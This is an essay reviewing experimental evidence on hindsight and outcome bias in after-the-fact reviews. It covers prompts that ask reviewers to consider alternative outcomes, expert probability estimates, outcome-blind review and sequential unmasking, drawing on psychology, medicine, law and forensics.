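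Reviewers who practice the exercise a few times may go on to do it unprompted, and there is some evidence for this, though not from studies of hindsight. Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues describe a 2004 study by Hirt and others in which basketball fans predicted the winner of a division. Considering another strong team as the winner made their forecasts less biased. Considering a weak team helped less, because its victory was harder to imagine. Among people high in need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy thinking hard, the benefit carried over to predictions about American football and about the best television comedy. But an organization can't count on all its reviewers being like that.

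In *Learning to Consider Alternative Causes*, Munnich, Hoffmann and colleagues designed a test that is closer to what reviewers need. Participants read about five psychology studies, and some had to estimate a missing result and suggest possible causes before they saw the answer. A week later, everyone judged new studies without a prompt. The published abstract describes the design but gives no results, so it is still unclear whether the habit lasts a week. Until that is known, the form should include the prompt for every case.

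### A prompt for reviewers

For the engineer's case, the form could read as follows:

> The company lost data after this update. Imagine that the engineer made the same decision, with the same information, and the data survived. Using facts from the file, write down two ways the data could have survived. Then write down one reason the loss could have happened. If you find this hard, it may be because you don't know the system well. Next, estimate how likely the loss was at the time of the decision, and then rate the decision.

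The advice to have evaluators write down alternatives is based on comparing separate studies. Kamin and Rachlinski's judge asked mock jurors to think of other ways the flood could have gone, and Fischhoff's warning included advice to look for reasons in favor of the wrong answer. Neither had a detectable effect, whereas the neuropsychologists, who had to write down their reasons, showed less bias. Nobody seems to have compared thinking with writing in one experiment, so the difference could have other causes. Writing at least lets an organization see who has skipped the exercise. In Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues' first experiment, people who had learned and explained the real result wrote the shortest accounts of an alternative, perhaps because they put less effort into it.

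Most people can manage two. The experiments on long lists are too doubtful to show that asking for ten would do harm, but the neuropsychologists benefited from listing a single reason for each diagnosis, and a longer list takes more time for no proven gain. The sentence about not knowing the system comes from Sanna and Schwarz's 2003 experiment and is equally uncertain. It takes no effort to include, though an expert who knows the system thoroughly should ignore it.

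Reviewers also write a reason for the loss, as in the neuropsychologists' exercise, to prevent overcorrection. Some updates are reckless, and a reviewer who has written only about how things could have gone well may judge a careless engineer too leniently. The writing comes before the rating because a reviewer who has already given a 4 may look for reasons to defend it. Reviewers may even be able to do the exercise earlier. Hirt and Markman mention a 1982 experiment by Anderson in which people explained both possible outcomes before they saw any evidence, and this also reduced bias.

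An organization can test the prompt by giving the same file to three groups: people who don't know the outcome, people who know it, and people who know it and answer the prompt. The prompt works if the third group's estimates and ratings are closer to the first group's than the second group's are. Detecting a small improvement of d = 0.2 would take almost 400 people in each group, far more than most review teams have. A small trial could detect a large benefit or a serious backfire, but it would miss most smaller effects.

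## Fixing the probability of harm independently of the outcome

Evaluators who write down other possible outcomes must still estimate for themselves how likely the harm was. Another remedy is to give them a probability that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as a forecast from before the decision or an expert's estimate. In experiments with two different stories, an expert's estimate nearly removed the effect of the outcome on judgments of risk. It reduced the effect on blame and punishment by about half in one story and a quarter in the other. Estimates that evaluators made themselves before they heard the outcome helped less.

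### From outcome to blame

Fixing the probability of harm is meant to correct the first step in a chain of inferences. A reviewer who knows about the data loss puts its chance at 35% instead of 15%. She concludes that the engineer should have noticed such a large risk, finds the engineer negligent, and assigns more blame. Only her estimate is mistaken, since someone who really took a 35% risk with the company's data would deserve more blame than someone who took a 15% risk. If she starts from a fixed 15%, the later steps should lead her to the right judgment.

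Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, had found that perceived negligence links the perceived probability of harm to blame. Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, tested the whole chain from outcome to blame, and three ways to break it, in ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. All the experiments used the same two stories, so their remedies can be compared more closely than those in most of this literature.

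The main story concerns Ms. Russel, a strawberry farmer who houses seasonal workers near a river that flooded two years ago. In previous years she took precautions against flooding. This year she believes there will be no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens instead. In the neutral ending, the river stays low all season. In the bad ending, an unforeseen downpour floods the houses, injures several workers, and kills one worker and his two children.

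Participants then gave six ratings, always in this order:

- Objective probability: how likely a flood was that year "from an objective point of view" (0–100).
- Subjective probability: whether Ms. Russel had good reasons to believe there would be no flood (0–100). Less agreement counts as a higher subjective probability of a flood.
- Recklessness: whether she was aware of a substantial risk (1–7).
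- Negligence: whether she should have been aware of a substantial risk (1–7).
- Blame: how blameworthy she was for not installing the flood protection (1–7).
- Punishment: how much punishment she deserved for it (1–7).

Among 169 people who each read one ending, all six ratings were significantly higher when the story ended in a flood. The ending affected blame through subjective probability and negligence, and it had no significant direct effect once Kneer and Skoczeń took these into account. For punishment, however, perceived risk and negligence explained only about a third of the effect, and the rest came directly from the outcome.

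This kind of analysis can't prove whether people judged the risk or the blame first, because it relies on correlations between answers they gave within a few minutes. Some participants may have decided to blame the farmer and then adjusted their answers about risk to match, as some of Kamin and Rachlinski's mock jurors may have done. A better test is to change the perceived probability, as the expert's figure does, and see whether blame changes too.

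### Whether the difference is a bias

Another 84 people read both endings side by side, with one farmer renamed Ms. Miller. The outcome effects were much smaller: d = 0.49 for blame, 0.63 for punishment, and less for everything else. About 80% of participants gave the two farmers the same negligence and recklessness ratings, and probabilities within five points. Only 49% gave them the same punishment. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that most people don't think probability or negligence should depend on the outcome, so the larger differences between separate groups must be errors.

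That conclusion seems premature for objective probability, because a flood is evidence about the river. Someone who hears about two identical farms, one flooded and one dry, has the same evidence about both and should give both the same probability. Rational evaluators would therefore also give different probabilities if separate groups each judged one farm, but the same probability if they judged both farms side by side. Nobes et al. likewise raise rational updating as an alternative explanation to hindsight bias in judgments of accidents.

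The question about Ms. Russel's reasons is better evidence of bias, because it concerns her position before the harvest and, in the bad ending, nobody saw the storm coming. The flood still had a large effect on the answers (d = 0.78), larger than its effect on answers about objective probability (d = 0.66).

### Three remedies for the same story

In the first test of a remedy, 175 people rated both probabilities before they learned the outcome and again afterward. Kneer and Skoczeń randomly assigned people to either this experiment or the baseline. The outcome effect on subjective probability fell from d = 0.78 to 0.49, but neither this reduction nor any of the others was statistically significant. Forgetting can't explain much of the remaining effect, because participants had given their first estimates only minutes earlier and could have repeated them. Kneer and Skoczeń note that Karlovac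 and Darley reported better results with prior estimates in 1988.

In another experiment, with 321 people, some participants read both possible endings and then learned which one had happened, without having to write anything. The outcome effect on punishment was d = 1.22 among people who read one ending and 0.44 among those who read both. For blame, it was 0.94 and 0.48. Among people who read both endings, the effects on the other four ratings were no longer significant. The reduction was significant for punishment, subjective probability, negligence and recklessness, but not for blame (p = .066) or objective probability (p = .26). In Kamin and Rachlinski's study, the judge only asked mock jurors to imagine other endings, which had no detectable benefit, so supplying a concrete alternative may help.

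The third remedy was the expert. After the ending, 169 people read that the case had gone to court, where an expert witness stated that there had been a 5% chance of a flood that year. These are the outcome effects (d) with and without the expert, and with a prior estimate:

| Rating | No remedy | Own estimate first | Expert's 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective probability | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
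| Subjective probability | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Recklessness | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Negligence | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Blame | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Punishment | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

With the expert's figure, only the effects on blame and punishment remained significant. Fixing the probability also weakened the effects on negligence and blame, which is the best evidence for the causal chain. But the estimated effect on negligence was still 0.28, and given the sample size, a rough 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.58. Some of the remaining effect on blame could therefore come from differences in perceived risk or negligence, although Kneer and Skoczeń say it can't.

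The expert experiment has two limitations. Its participants were recruited separately from those in the baseline experiment, rather than randomly assigned to have an expert or not, and Kneer and Skoczeń excluded 69 of 238 people, compared with 26 of 195 in the baseline. Participants also read about a court case even when there had been no flood. A lawsuit might make the lucky farmer look worse, which would shrink the gap between the endings without anyone judging the unlucky farmer more fairly. Reading about a fatal flood that didn't happen could have the same effect in the experiment with two endings. Nobody rated negligence or blame without knowing an ending, so there is no foresight judgment to check this against.

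### The second story and the pooled results

Kneer and Skoczeń repeated all five experiments with a story about John, who tests a newly repaired car on a highway that is usually deserted and speeds through an intersection. In one version no other car is in sight, and in the other he hits a car and injures its driver. When no remedy was applied, the crash raised every rating except recklessness. When participants compared the two versions side by side, 86% assigned equal blame in both cases, but only 48% assigned equal punishment.

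With the remedies, the outcome again had no significant effect on perceived risk or negligence. Results for blame were less consistent. The outcome effect was d = 0.52 without a remedy, 0.68 when people made their own estimate first, and 0.40 with the expert, and it was no longer significant when people read both endings. The expert reduced the effect on blame much less here than in the flood story. For punishment, the effect fell from 1.45 to 0.91 with a prior estimate, 0.91 with both endings, and 1.12 with the expert.

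Kneer and Skoczeń then pooled the two stories and tested whether each remedy reduced the outcome effect compared with no remedy. The table gives the p-value for each test, which is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the remedy did nothing. By convention, a p-value below .05 counts as significant.

| Rating | Own estimate first | Both endings shown | Expert's figure |
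| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective probability | .140 | .024 | .011 |
| Subjective probability | .001 | <.001 | <.001 |
| Recklessness | .124 | .536 | .048 |
| Negligence | .101 | .004 | .009 |
| Blame | .337 | .009 | .027 |
| Punishment | .015 | <.001 | .005 |

Compared with no remedy, the expert's figure reduced the effect of the outcome on all six ratings, although the result for recklessness is borderline. Showing both endings reduced it on five. The paper's text also reports a significant reduction for recklessness, the sixth rating, but its table gives p = .536. A prior estimate reduced the effect only for subjective probability and punishment. The 18 tests were not corrected for multiple comparisons, so the p-values just below .05 deserve less confidence than the smallest ones.

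None of these tests compares one remedy with another. Kneer and Skoczeń write that the expert's figure worked best, and it left very little effect on objective probability. For punishment, however, showing both endings left a smaller effect in both stories. In the flood story, the effect was 0.44 with both endings and 0.63 with the expert's figure. That difference of 0.19 has a rough 95% margin of 0.44 either way, so the experiments can't rank these two remedies. They also can't show that a prior estimate is worse than the others. It did not reach significance on four ratings where the expert's figure did, but that doesn't establish a significant difference between the two.

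### Why people put the risk above 5%

More than half of the participants who read the expert's statement still rated the objective probability of a flood above 5%. Kneer and Skoczeń take this as a sign that people find it hard to judge a probability in hindsight even when they are told the answer. They suggest that a more prominent figure might work better.

Hindsight can't be the main reason, though. Average ratings hardly differed between the endings (d = 0.10), so people who read that the river stayed low probably overshot about as much as people who read about the deaths.

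The rating scale may explain part of it. Kneer and Skoczeń mention that participants had trouble setting the online slider to an exact value, especially on a phone. When the right answer is 5%, the scale has only five points below it and 95 above, so imprecise answers can be too high by much more than they can be too low. People also tend to avoid the ends of a scale. Poulton (1994), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, calls this the response contraction bias and argues that it can distort people's reports of their earlier forecasts at least as much as hindsight does.

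Some participants may simply have disagreed with the expert, since the river had flooded two years earlier. An expert's figure fixes the probability completely only for evaluators who fully trust it, and the others have reason to revise their estimates when they learn the outcome. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that the expert's estimate of 5% is right, and a 10% chance that the true risk was 30%. Her overall estimate is 7.5%. By Bayes' rule, a flood should raise it to 15%, and a dry season should lower it to 6.9%.

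The experiments also used a low probability of flooding, which favors the farmer. If an expert had put it at 40%, people might have found the farmer negligent whether or not the river flooded. The remedy would still have worked, because its purpose is to make the verdict depend on the risk.

### Why punishment still depends on the outcome

Even when participants compared the two farmers directly and saw that only the outcome differed, about half thought the unlucky one deserved a different punishment. Kneer and Skoczeń suggest that people want punishment to do more than express a moral judgment, for example to deter others or stop an offender from causing more harm.

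*They should have known better*, a pair of studies about a driver, found that most participants assigned severe punishment when, and only when, the driver had been negligent and the outcome was bad. If people reason this way, correcting their estimate of the probability of harm can clear a driver who wasn't negligent, but it won't make them punish a negligent driver who caused no harm as severely as one who did.

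Some of the outcome's effect on punishment still looks like error, because all three remedies reduced it. A reviewer who overestimates the risk will probably also choose too harsh a penalty. The rest of the effect reflects a view about what punishment is for, which better estimates of risk can't change. These results are a good reason to distinguish outcome bias from hindsight bias, although Bernstein et al. (2016) list the first as another name for the second. Even when evaluators' estimates of the risk were nearly equal, the outcome affected what they thought the farmer deserved.

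### Earlier notes and logged forecasts

With a written forecast, nobody has to rely on memory, which misled the students whom Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) questioned about President Nixon's trips. It is less certain that the forecast changes how someone judges the case.

Davies (1987), in *Reduction of hindsight bias by restoration of foresight perspective*, studied whether people can recover their earlier point of view by taking in the possibilities more thoroughly beforehand or by retrieving their earlier thoughts afterward, for example from their own notes. Roese and Vohs count this work among the successes of consider-the-opposite, which makes sense because notes made before an outcome usually contain reasons for several possible outcomes. The prior estimates in the flood experiment may have helped so little because they were numbers without such reasons.

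Poulton also concludes that remembering a forecast can reduce hindsight bias, and that asking people for a reason when they make the forecast helps because the reason makes it easier to remember. Asking for a reason when they recall the forecast can also help, as can warning them that they will have to give one. So a useful entry in the engineer's log would read "15% chance of data loss, because the last backup is a day old and this update has failed once before", rather than just "15%".

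These findings concern people's memory of their own forecasts, but an incident reviewer usually reads someone else's. There seems to be little direct evidence on whether a log written by the engineer makes a reviewer's verdict fairer.

A log with times can also correct mistakes about when a warning sign appeared. Roese and Vohs describe a 2009 study by Fessel, Epstude and Roese in which people repeatedly estimated the likelihood of an outcome as events unfolded, and later tried to reproduce their estimates. They remembered the rises and falls well but placed them too early. A reviewer could make the same mistake about the engineer and assume that a warning sign was obvious at two o'clock when, according to the log, it first appeared at four.

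### Whose estimate to use

The engineer, the reviewer and an outside expert can each supply a probability, and each figure answers a different question.

A forecast by the decision maker shows what that person believed. It helps to establish recklessness, which depends on whether someone knew about a substantial risk. It can't establish that the belief was reasonable. Ms. Russel could have written "no flood this year" in her diary and still have been negligent. People who expect a review also have a motive to log whatever number would protect them, so reviewers should check the stated reasons against the file. (The same difficulty arises with an AI agent that logs its own estimates of risk.)

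An account given after the event is a poor substitute for an estimate made without knowing the outcome. *Tackling the Monday-Morning Quarterback* (Louie, Rajan and Sibley, 2007) reviews evidence that decision makers show hindsight bias after successes but not after failures, when they tend to think their idea should have worked. Observers often show the bias after both. The engineer and the reviewer may therefore sincerely disagree about how foreseeable the loss was, and the engineer's testimony can't settle the disagreement.

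If the evaluator estimates the probability of harm herself, she has to do it before she hears the outcome, which is hard to arrange when the outcome is the reason for the review. Kneer and Skoczeń consider this impractical for courts. Their participants could also give a new estimate after learning the outcome, and the outcome influenced it. The study didn't test a rule that evaluators must keep their first estimate. Such a rule would prevent the outcome from changing the estimate, but it would also preserve any mistake in it, and a reviewer who knows little about servers may start with a bad estimate.

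An independent expert should know more about the risk, but is often called in only after something has gone wrong. In the flood experiment, Kneer and Skoczeń had the expert say 5% whatever the outcome, so the experiment shows how people use an unbiased estimate but not how to get one. A real hydrologist who has seen photographs of the flooded houses might say 15%. Strohmaier and colleagues found that insolvency specialists, despite their long experience, gave higher probabilities of bankruptcy when they knew the company had failed. An evaluator who trusts a biased expert adopts the expert's hindsight bias, and may be more confident in the expert's estimate than she would have been in her own.

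The simplest precaution is to give the expert the case file with the outcome removed. The organization could also use past failure rates, but it has to choose the comparison group carefully. Suppose its records show 3 losses in 300 similar updates, a rate of 1%. Someone who knows that the failed server was old might count only old servers and find 3 losses in 20 updates, or 15%. The narrower group may well be the right one if the engineer knew the server's age and had reason to think it mattered. But someone who doesn't know what went wrong should choose the group.

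Experts also differ in how much practice they have had at correcting their estimates. Roese and Vohs note that weather forecasters get regular feedback on their predictions, while clinical psychologists and stockbrokers get much less, and it is harder to interpret. How an expert presents the case also matters. In a 2006 experiment they describe, showing a road accident as a computer animation more than doubled hindsight bias compared with text and a diagram. An expert who states a careful 5% and then plays a realistic animation of the flood could undo much of the estimate's benefit.

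In American and British courts, each side chooses its own experts, so one may tell the jury that the probability of harm was 5% and another that it was 40%. Kneer and Skoczeń suggest that such testimony should reflect the scientific consensus, because it has so much influence. Where there is no consensus, a single agreed figure would make the risk look better understood than it was. Giving evaluators both estimates, with the reasons for each, would be more accurate, although jurors who know about the flood may then find the 40% estimate more convincing.

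## Hiding the outcome from reviewers

Outcome-blind review removes the whole outcome effect if the outcome stays hidden, because an outcome can't influence reviewers who never learn it. Counter-explanations and expert estimates have usually removed only part of the effect. Hiding the outcome is difficult, though, because reviewers know that most organizations review a decision only after something has gone wrong, so they can guess that the outcome was bad.

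### Why withholding differs from disregarding

A reviewer who must disregard the data loss has to correct for an influence she can't easily measure, and hiding the loss from her removes that need. She also doesn't have to agree that outcomes are irrelevant, so blinding would also work for people who think outcomes should count, like most of Aiyer and colleagues' participants.

Dror (2025) argues in *Biased and Biasing* that willpower doesn't remove cognitive bias and can strengthen it, because trying to suppress a thought can bring it back. In *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, a survey of more than 400 forensic scientists from 21 countries, most agreed that bias is a problem in their field, but few thought it affected them personally. Many felt that willpower was enough to prevent bias and opposed procedures that other sciences commonly use against it. So if an organization makes blinding optional,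 the reviewers who need it may not ask for it.

Unlike a warning, blinding requires someone who knows the outcome to prepare the file, and it removes any legitimate evidence that the outcome contains.

### How much the outcome sways expert reviewers

Blinding can remove at most the effect of knowing the outcome, so the size of that effect among professionals shows the most an organization could gain. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 practicing anesthesiologists cases from a set of 21 in which a patient had been harmed under anesthesia. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only the severity of the injury, from temporary to permanent or the reverse. Reviewers saw only one version of any case and didn't know what the study was about. They rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible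 to judge.

When Caplan and colleagues changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points. When they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one, it rose by 28 points. Ratings changed in both directions, so the reviewers weren't simply responding to worse care in the files that had originally ended badly. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs, which the researchers had chosen to cover eight recognized types of complication. Hugh and Dekker, in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in the social construction of medical negligence*, point out that reviewers were also more willing to give a verdict at all when the injury was severe. Reviewers may need less information to judge a case when they know the patient was badly hurt.

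Every version included an injury, so the experiment can't show what the reviewers would have thought without knowing of any harm. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, filled this gap. They gave 191 Dutch physicians, mostly emergency specialists, four cases with a good outcome, a bad outcome or none. The physicians rated the care and estimated how likely a bad outcome had been. These are the results for three of the cases:

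| Case, with quality of care set in advance | Measure | Outcome hidden | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abdominal pain (good) | Rated care adequate | 84% | 88% | 44% |
| | Estimated chance of bad outcome | 14.9% | 20.0% | 32.4% |
| Trauma (below average) | Rated care adequate | 31% | 43% | 9% |
| | Estimated chance of bad outcome | 32.1% | 31.5% | 43.5% |
| Chest pain (poor) | Rated care adequate | 8% | 24% | 5% |
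| | Estimated chance of bad outcome | 49.2% | 38.2% | 62.2% |

In the abdominal case, learning of a bad outcome cut approval by 40 points, while learning of a good one added only 4. In the chest pain case, hardly anyone approved of the care when the outcome was hidden, so a bad outcome could not lower approval much, but a good one tripled it. Blind review would therefore have protected the physician who treated the abdominal pain from the effect of a bad outcome, but denied the physician who treated the chest pain the benefit of a good one. The chest pain result is less certain, because only about 60 physicians saw each version and the 95% intervals overlap slightly (4–18% with the outcome hidden, 15–37% with a good outcome). Still, it is a good reason not to assume that blinding makes reviews more lenient.

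The fourth case, a headache with excellent care, showed no significant effect on either measure. Plaum and colleagues suggest that the bad outcome was so rare that everyone recognized it as bad luck. Years of experience made no difference to the ratings.

*Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, a post on the St Emlyn's medical blog, describes a 2019 experiment in which Banham-Hall and Stevens found a similar pattern among British doctors. They had 93 clinicians score the care in three sets of case notes from 1 to 5. In each case, the patient either recovered or died soon after leaving the hospital. For a patient with a swollen leg, the clinicians scored the same care as good after a recovery and poor after a death (p < .00001). For a headache, they scored it as adequate after a recovery and poor after a death (p = .0003). Scores for a chest pain case showed no such difference. Senior doctors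 were as biased as junior ones. British hospitals have a legal duty to be open with families about errors, so Banham-Hall and Stevens predict that hospitals will tell some families that an error killed a patient when it didn't.

Knowing the outcome doesn't always change reviewers' verdicts, even when it changes their estimates of risk. In another experiment, 235 American psychiatrists read two short charts. In one, a psychiatrist sent a man with suicidal thoughts home from an emergency room. In the other, a psychiatrist released an inpatient with homicidal thoughts after 12 days. About half the participants learned that the first patient had shot himself two days later and that the second had stabbed a man to death within five days. Everyone had to rely only on the chart. Those who knew the outcomes rated the risk significantly higher on a seven-point scale, but were not significantly more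 likely to find that the care fell below the accepted standard.

Members of a professional academy for psychiatry and the law did not show a significant rise even in their risk ratings. Training and experience in court work may have protected them from the bias. However, members who did not know the outcome rated the risk higher than other psychiatrists did, and in the violence case they were also more likely to find negligence. Perhaps people who often review cases for lawyers assume that any case they receive ended badly. If so, hiding the outcome would do little to reduce their bias unless they had reason to believe some of the cases had ended well.

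A British study of negligence experts found a weaker effect. Forty-two general practitioners who write expert reports judged whether a colleague had breached the duty of care in six scenarios, and 21 of them were told the outcomes. Those 21 were less likely to support the colleague, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The experts also disagreed considerably about the same scenarios, with "doves" excusing conduct that "hawks" condemned, and hiding the outcome can't resolve such disagreement.

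### A disputed scan

A blind reviewer can also redo the original task instead of evaluating the person who did it. Semelka, Ryan and colleagues (2010), in *Objective Determination of Standard of Care*, sent 31 radiologists six CT scans as a sample of what an emergency department might see. One scan came from a settled lawsuit. Four radiologists working as expert witnesses for the plaintiff had identified three abnormalities on the scan that the original radiologist had not reported. The 31 radiologists knew nothing about the patient's outcome or the lawsuit.

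| Finding by the paid experts | Blind radiologists who reported it |
| --- | --- |
| Fracture of the third thoracic vertebra | 0 of 31 |
| Fracture of the tenth thoracic vertebra | 19 of 31 |
| Joints at the tenth vertebra 1 mm too wide | 0 of 31 |

According to Live Science's *Use of Expert Testimony Questioned in Malpractice*, the lawsuit depended on the widened joints. None of the 31 radiologists reported them. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because HealthDay's *Blinded Radiologists, Expert Witnesses Differ in Conclusions* reports that 30 of the 31 identified every finding in a similar trauma scan that had not led to a lawsuit. When none of 31 radiologists report a finding, probably fewer than about 10% of comparable radiologists would report it. This estimate is more useful to a court than an expert's opinion that the abnormality "should have been obvious", because it measures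 how obvious the abnormality was.

Most of the 31 blind readers reported the fracture of the tenth vertebra, so their readings don't entirely clear the original radiologist. The blind readings also don't show how much hindsight influenced the experts. The experts may have known where to look because later scans had revealed an injury, as Live Science suggests, but the plaintiff's lawyers had also chosen and paid them, and one lawsuit isn't enough to separate these influences.

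### Blind to the outcome or blind to the client

Lawyers often use "blinded expert" to mean an expert who doesn't know which side is paying. Robertson and Yokum (2012) tested that kind of blinding in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*. An intermediary selects and pays the expert, who reviews the case without learning who asked for the review but may still know the outcome, such as a patient's death.

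The 275 mock jurors watched a video of a staged malpractice trial with two medical experts. In some versions, one expert was blinded, meaning that they did not know which side they were working for. Without a blinded expert, 46% of the jurors found negligence. A blinded expert roughly doubled the odds of a verdict for the side the expert supported. From 46%, the share finding negligence would rise to about 63% if the expert supported the patient and fall to about 30% if the expert supported the doctor. Simulated damages rose or fell by more than $100,000.

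These results show that jurors trust such experts more, but not that the experts are more accurate. They also provide no evidence about hiding outcomes. The case for hiding the client is still strong. Robertson and Yokum describe a 2004 study of asbestos lawsuits in which radiologists hired by plaintiffs' lawyers found abnormalities 95.9% of the time, while a second panel, commissioned by defendants' lawyers, found them 4.5% of the time. Neither figure is neutral, since each side chose its own radiologists. Hiding only the outcome might not reduce a gap like this.

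An organization faces the same problem when a reviewer knows that her manager wants to blame the engineer. It would need to hide both the data loss and the manager's view from her. In their literature review, *Expert witness blinding strategies to mitigate bias in radiology malpractice cases*, Durand, Robertson and colleagues (2014) conclude that suitable blinding can greatly reduce or eliminate many of these biases, but the technique has to match the bias.

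### Preparing the file

Someone other than the reviewer has to remove the outcome. Some forensic laboratories divide the work between a case manager, who knows the full background, and an examiner, who receives only what the analysis requires. For the engineer's update, a coordinator could collect the server logs, the messages and the company's backup policy, and remove anything dated after the engineer started the installation.

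Reviewers can infer a data loss from a request to restore files, a ticket titled "Incident" or a backup policy that the company revised the following week, even if the coordinator deletes the sentence "the data was lost". An unusually thorough file can also be a clue, because people rarely collect forty pages of logs about an uneventful update. The coordinator therefore needs the versions of documents that existed at the time of the decision, and should compile the same kind of file for every case.

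Outcome information is especially hard to remove from medical records. For this reason, Robinson and Mehta (2021), in *Bias in Radiology Litigation*, consider blinding impractical in most of medicine. They make an exception for radiology, where the dispute is usually about how an image was interpreted, and another expert can read the image afresh.

Cutting the record can also remove facts the reviewer needs. Suppose the engineer explained in a message after the loss that they had tested the previous night's copy before installing the update. A strict cut-off would delete the best evidence in their favor. The coordinator could keep the statement and remove the reference to the loss, but someone who knows the outcome may misjudge which facts matter, as Fischhoff's students did when they rated the statements about the Gurkha war. A fixed cut-off time is therefore a safer default than the coordinator's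 judgment of what is relevant. The reviewer should also be able to ask for missing facts, and a second person who doesn't know the outcome could check the finished file for gaps and for clues to the outcome.

In *Hindsight bias in medicolegal expert reports*, a letter about claims against general practitioners, Arnold (2002) proposes a method that needs no coordinator. The expert asks for all the doctor's notes on the patient and reads them from the beginning, before looking at the allegations or anything that happened after the incident. The expert therefore comes to the disputed consultation through the patient's earlier history, as the doctor did. But the method depends on self-discipline, and the expert still knows that somebody has complained.

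### Mixing in uneventful cases

If organizations ask for reviews only after harm, reviewers can guess that something went wrong even when the file doesn't reveal the outcome. Hugh and Dekker quote a radiologist who, whenever a lawyer sends X-rays, immediately wonders "what was missed on these films?" A reviewer with this suspicion looks harder than anyone would during routine work. Hugh and Dekker think that only slipping the films unannounced into a stack of ordinary X-rays would fully reproduce the original conditions.

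Robinson and Mehta call this the "sub-rosa" approach and list its practical problems. Hospital security rules generally forbid storing false patient information, and someone must be ready to play the referring doctor in case the radiologist calls with a question. The expert also has to agree to take part without recognizing the case when it arrives.

They describe two designs that are easier to run. In both, an intermediary places the disputed scan among similar ones, some normal and some abnormal, and tells the expert that at least one of them is the subject of a lawsuit. In the "second-read" design, the expert interprets each scan from scratch. In the "oversight" design, the expert also sees each original report and decides whether it met the standard of care. Robinson and Mehta write that lawyers have used these methods in more than 130 lawsuits and found them reliable. Because Robinson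 and Mehta run a company that sells such reviews, their account is weak evidence of how well the methods work.

The choice between these designs also matters outside radiology. A company could ask a reviewer what she would have done with the server before showing her what the engineer did. The engineer's choice then could not influence her answer by making one option seem natural or foolish. But engineers can reasonably choose differently, so she would still have to judge whether the engineer's choice was acceptable.

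The uneventful cases must resemble the harmful one. Suppose a reviewer receives ten files and knows that one ended in harm. Before reading, she should give each file a 10% chance of being that one. If one describes an old server with a complicated history, and such files are three times as common among harmful updates as among uneventful ones, Bayes' rule raises its chance to 25%. If only the harmful file mentions a missing backup, she will identify it almost at once. The coordinator should therefore look for uneventful updates in which someone also skipped the backup. After reviewers submit their ratings, the coordinator can test the selection by asking them to guess which file ended in harm. If they are right much more often than one time in ten, the files still contain clues to the outcome.

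Control cases also show how often reviewers criticize decisions that caused no trouble. If a reviewer finds serious faults in five of the nine uneventful updates, a serious fault in the tenth doesn't distinguish this engineer from others. The company may still need to change its practice, but the problem goes beyond one engineer's mistake.

Nine extra files for each incident is a lot of work. A company that reviews a random sample of all its decisions can do without them, because being selected no longer implies harm. *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review* (Merritt and Baram-Clothier, 2013) describes such a program in radiology. Between 2002 and 2008, experienced academic radiologists reviewed more than 12,600 randomly selected readings by 42 radiologists in five group practices, with 200 to 300 from each radiologist. One category on their rating scale included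 the words "no impact on care", so a rating form can bring consequences back into a review even when harm did not trigger it.

Reviewing a random sample of decisions also catches careless ones that ended well, which Plaum and colleagues say hospitals miss when they investigate only bad outcomes. But a random sample contains few rare disasters, so an organization still needs a separate way to review those.

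### Recording a judgment before the outcome is known

Reviewers often need to know the outcome eventually, for example to decide what to repair. Under staged release, they receive the case record first and the outcome only after they have recorded a judgment. Forensic scientists developed a similar procedure, which the 2008 letter *Sequential Unmasking* proposed for interpreting DNA evidence.

Dror illustrates this with fingerprints. An examiner who sees the suspect's print first may look for matching features in the smudged print from the crime scene, and find them. The examiner should instead document the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's. Similarly, jurors should listen to an unclear recording before they read a transcript, because reading it first would influence what they hear.

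A later version, linear sequential unmasking, restricts how far examiners can change their first analysis after seeing the suspect's print or DNA profile. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that examiners must document any change and state how confident they are in their conclusions. Examiners can then use new information to improve an analysis, and others can see whether they changed it because of that information or because of the expected answer.

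The expanded version, LSU-E, applies to evidence of any kind. An examiner starts with the evidence itself, then receives other relevant information in an order that depends on how biasing, objective and relevant it is. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a pathologist who examines the body before learning anything else about the death. *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) provides a worksheet that laboratories can use to plan and record this order.

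A review of the engineer's update could follow the same pattern:

| What the reviewer receives | What she records before seeing more |
| --- | --- |
| The record up to the decision, without the engineer's choice | What she would have done, and the chance of data loss if the engineer installed the update |
| The engineer's choice and reasons | A rating of the decision, her reasons and her confidence |
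| The outcome and the later record | Any change to the rating, and the new fact that justifies it |

The first rating should stay in the record, because the outcome can still affect a second one, as it did in Kneer and Skoczeń's flood experiment. A reviewer shows outcome bias if she lowers her rating from 6 to 4 because "the data was lost", but she has a good reason to lower it if she learns from a recovered log that the engineer ignored a warning. Some reviewers may make the opposite mistake and defend their first rating against good evidence. Calling the first rating provisional may help, but that is only a guess.

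Forensic research offers more evidence of bias than evidence that hiding information reduces it. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko, which found 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines in which expectations had influenced judgments. These studies don't show that a laboratory that adopts the whole procedure will make fewer errors. One experiment, in which fingerprint experts and students compared fingerprints and shoe marks, found no effect of hiding case information. *Decision-making at the crime scene* observes that it is also unclear how investigators can apply LSU-E outside the laboratory, because they may have to decide what to look for before they have examined anything.

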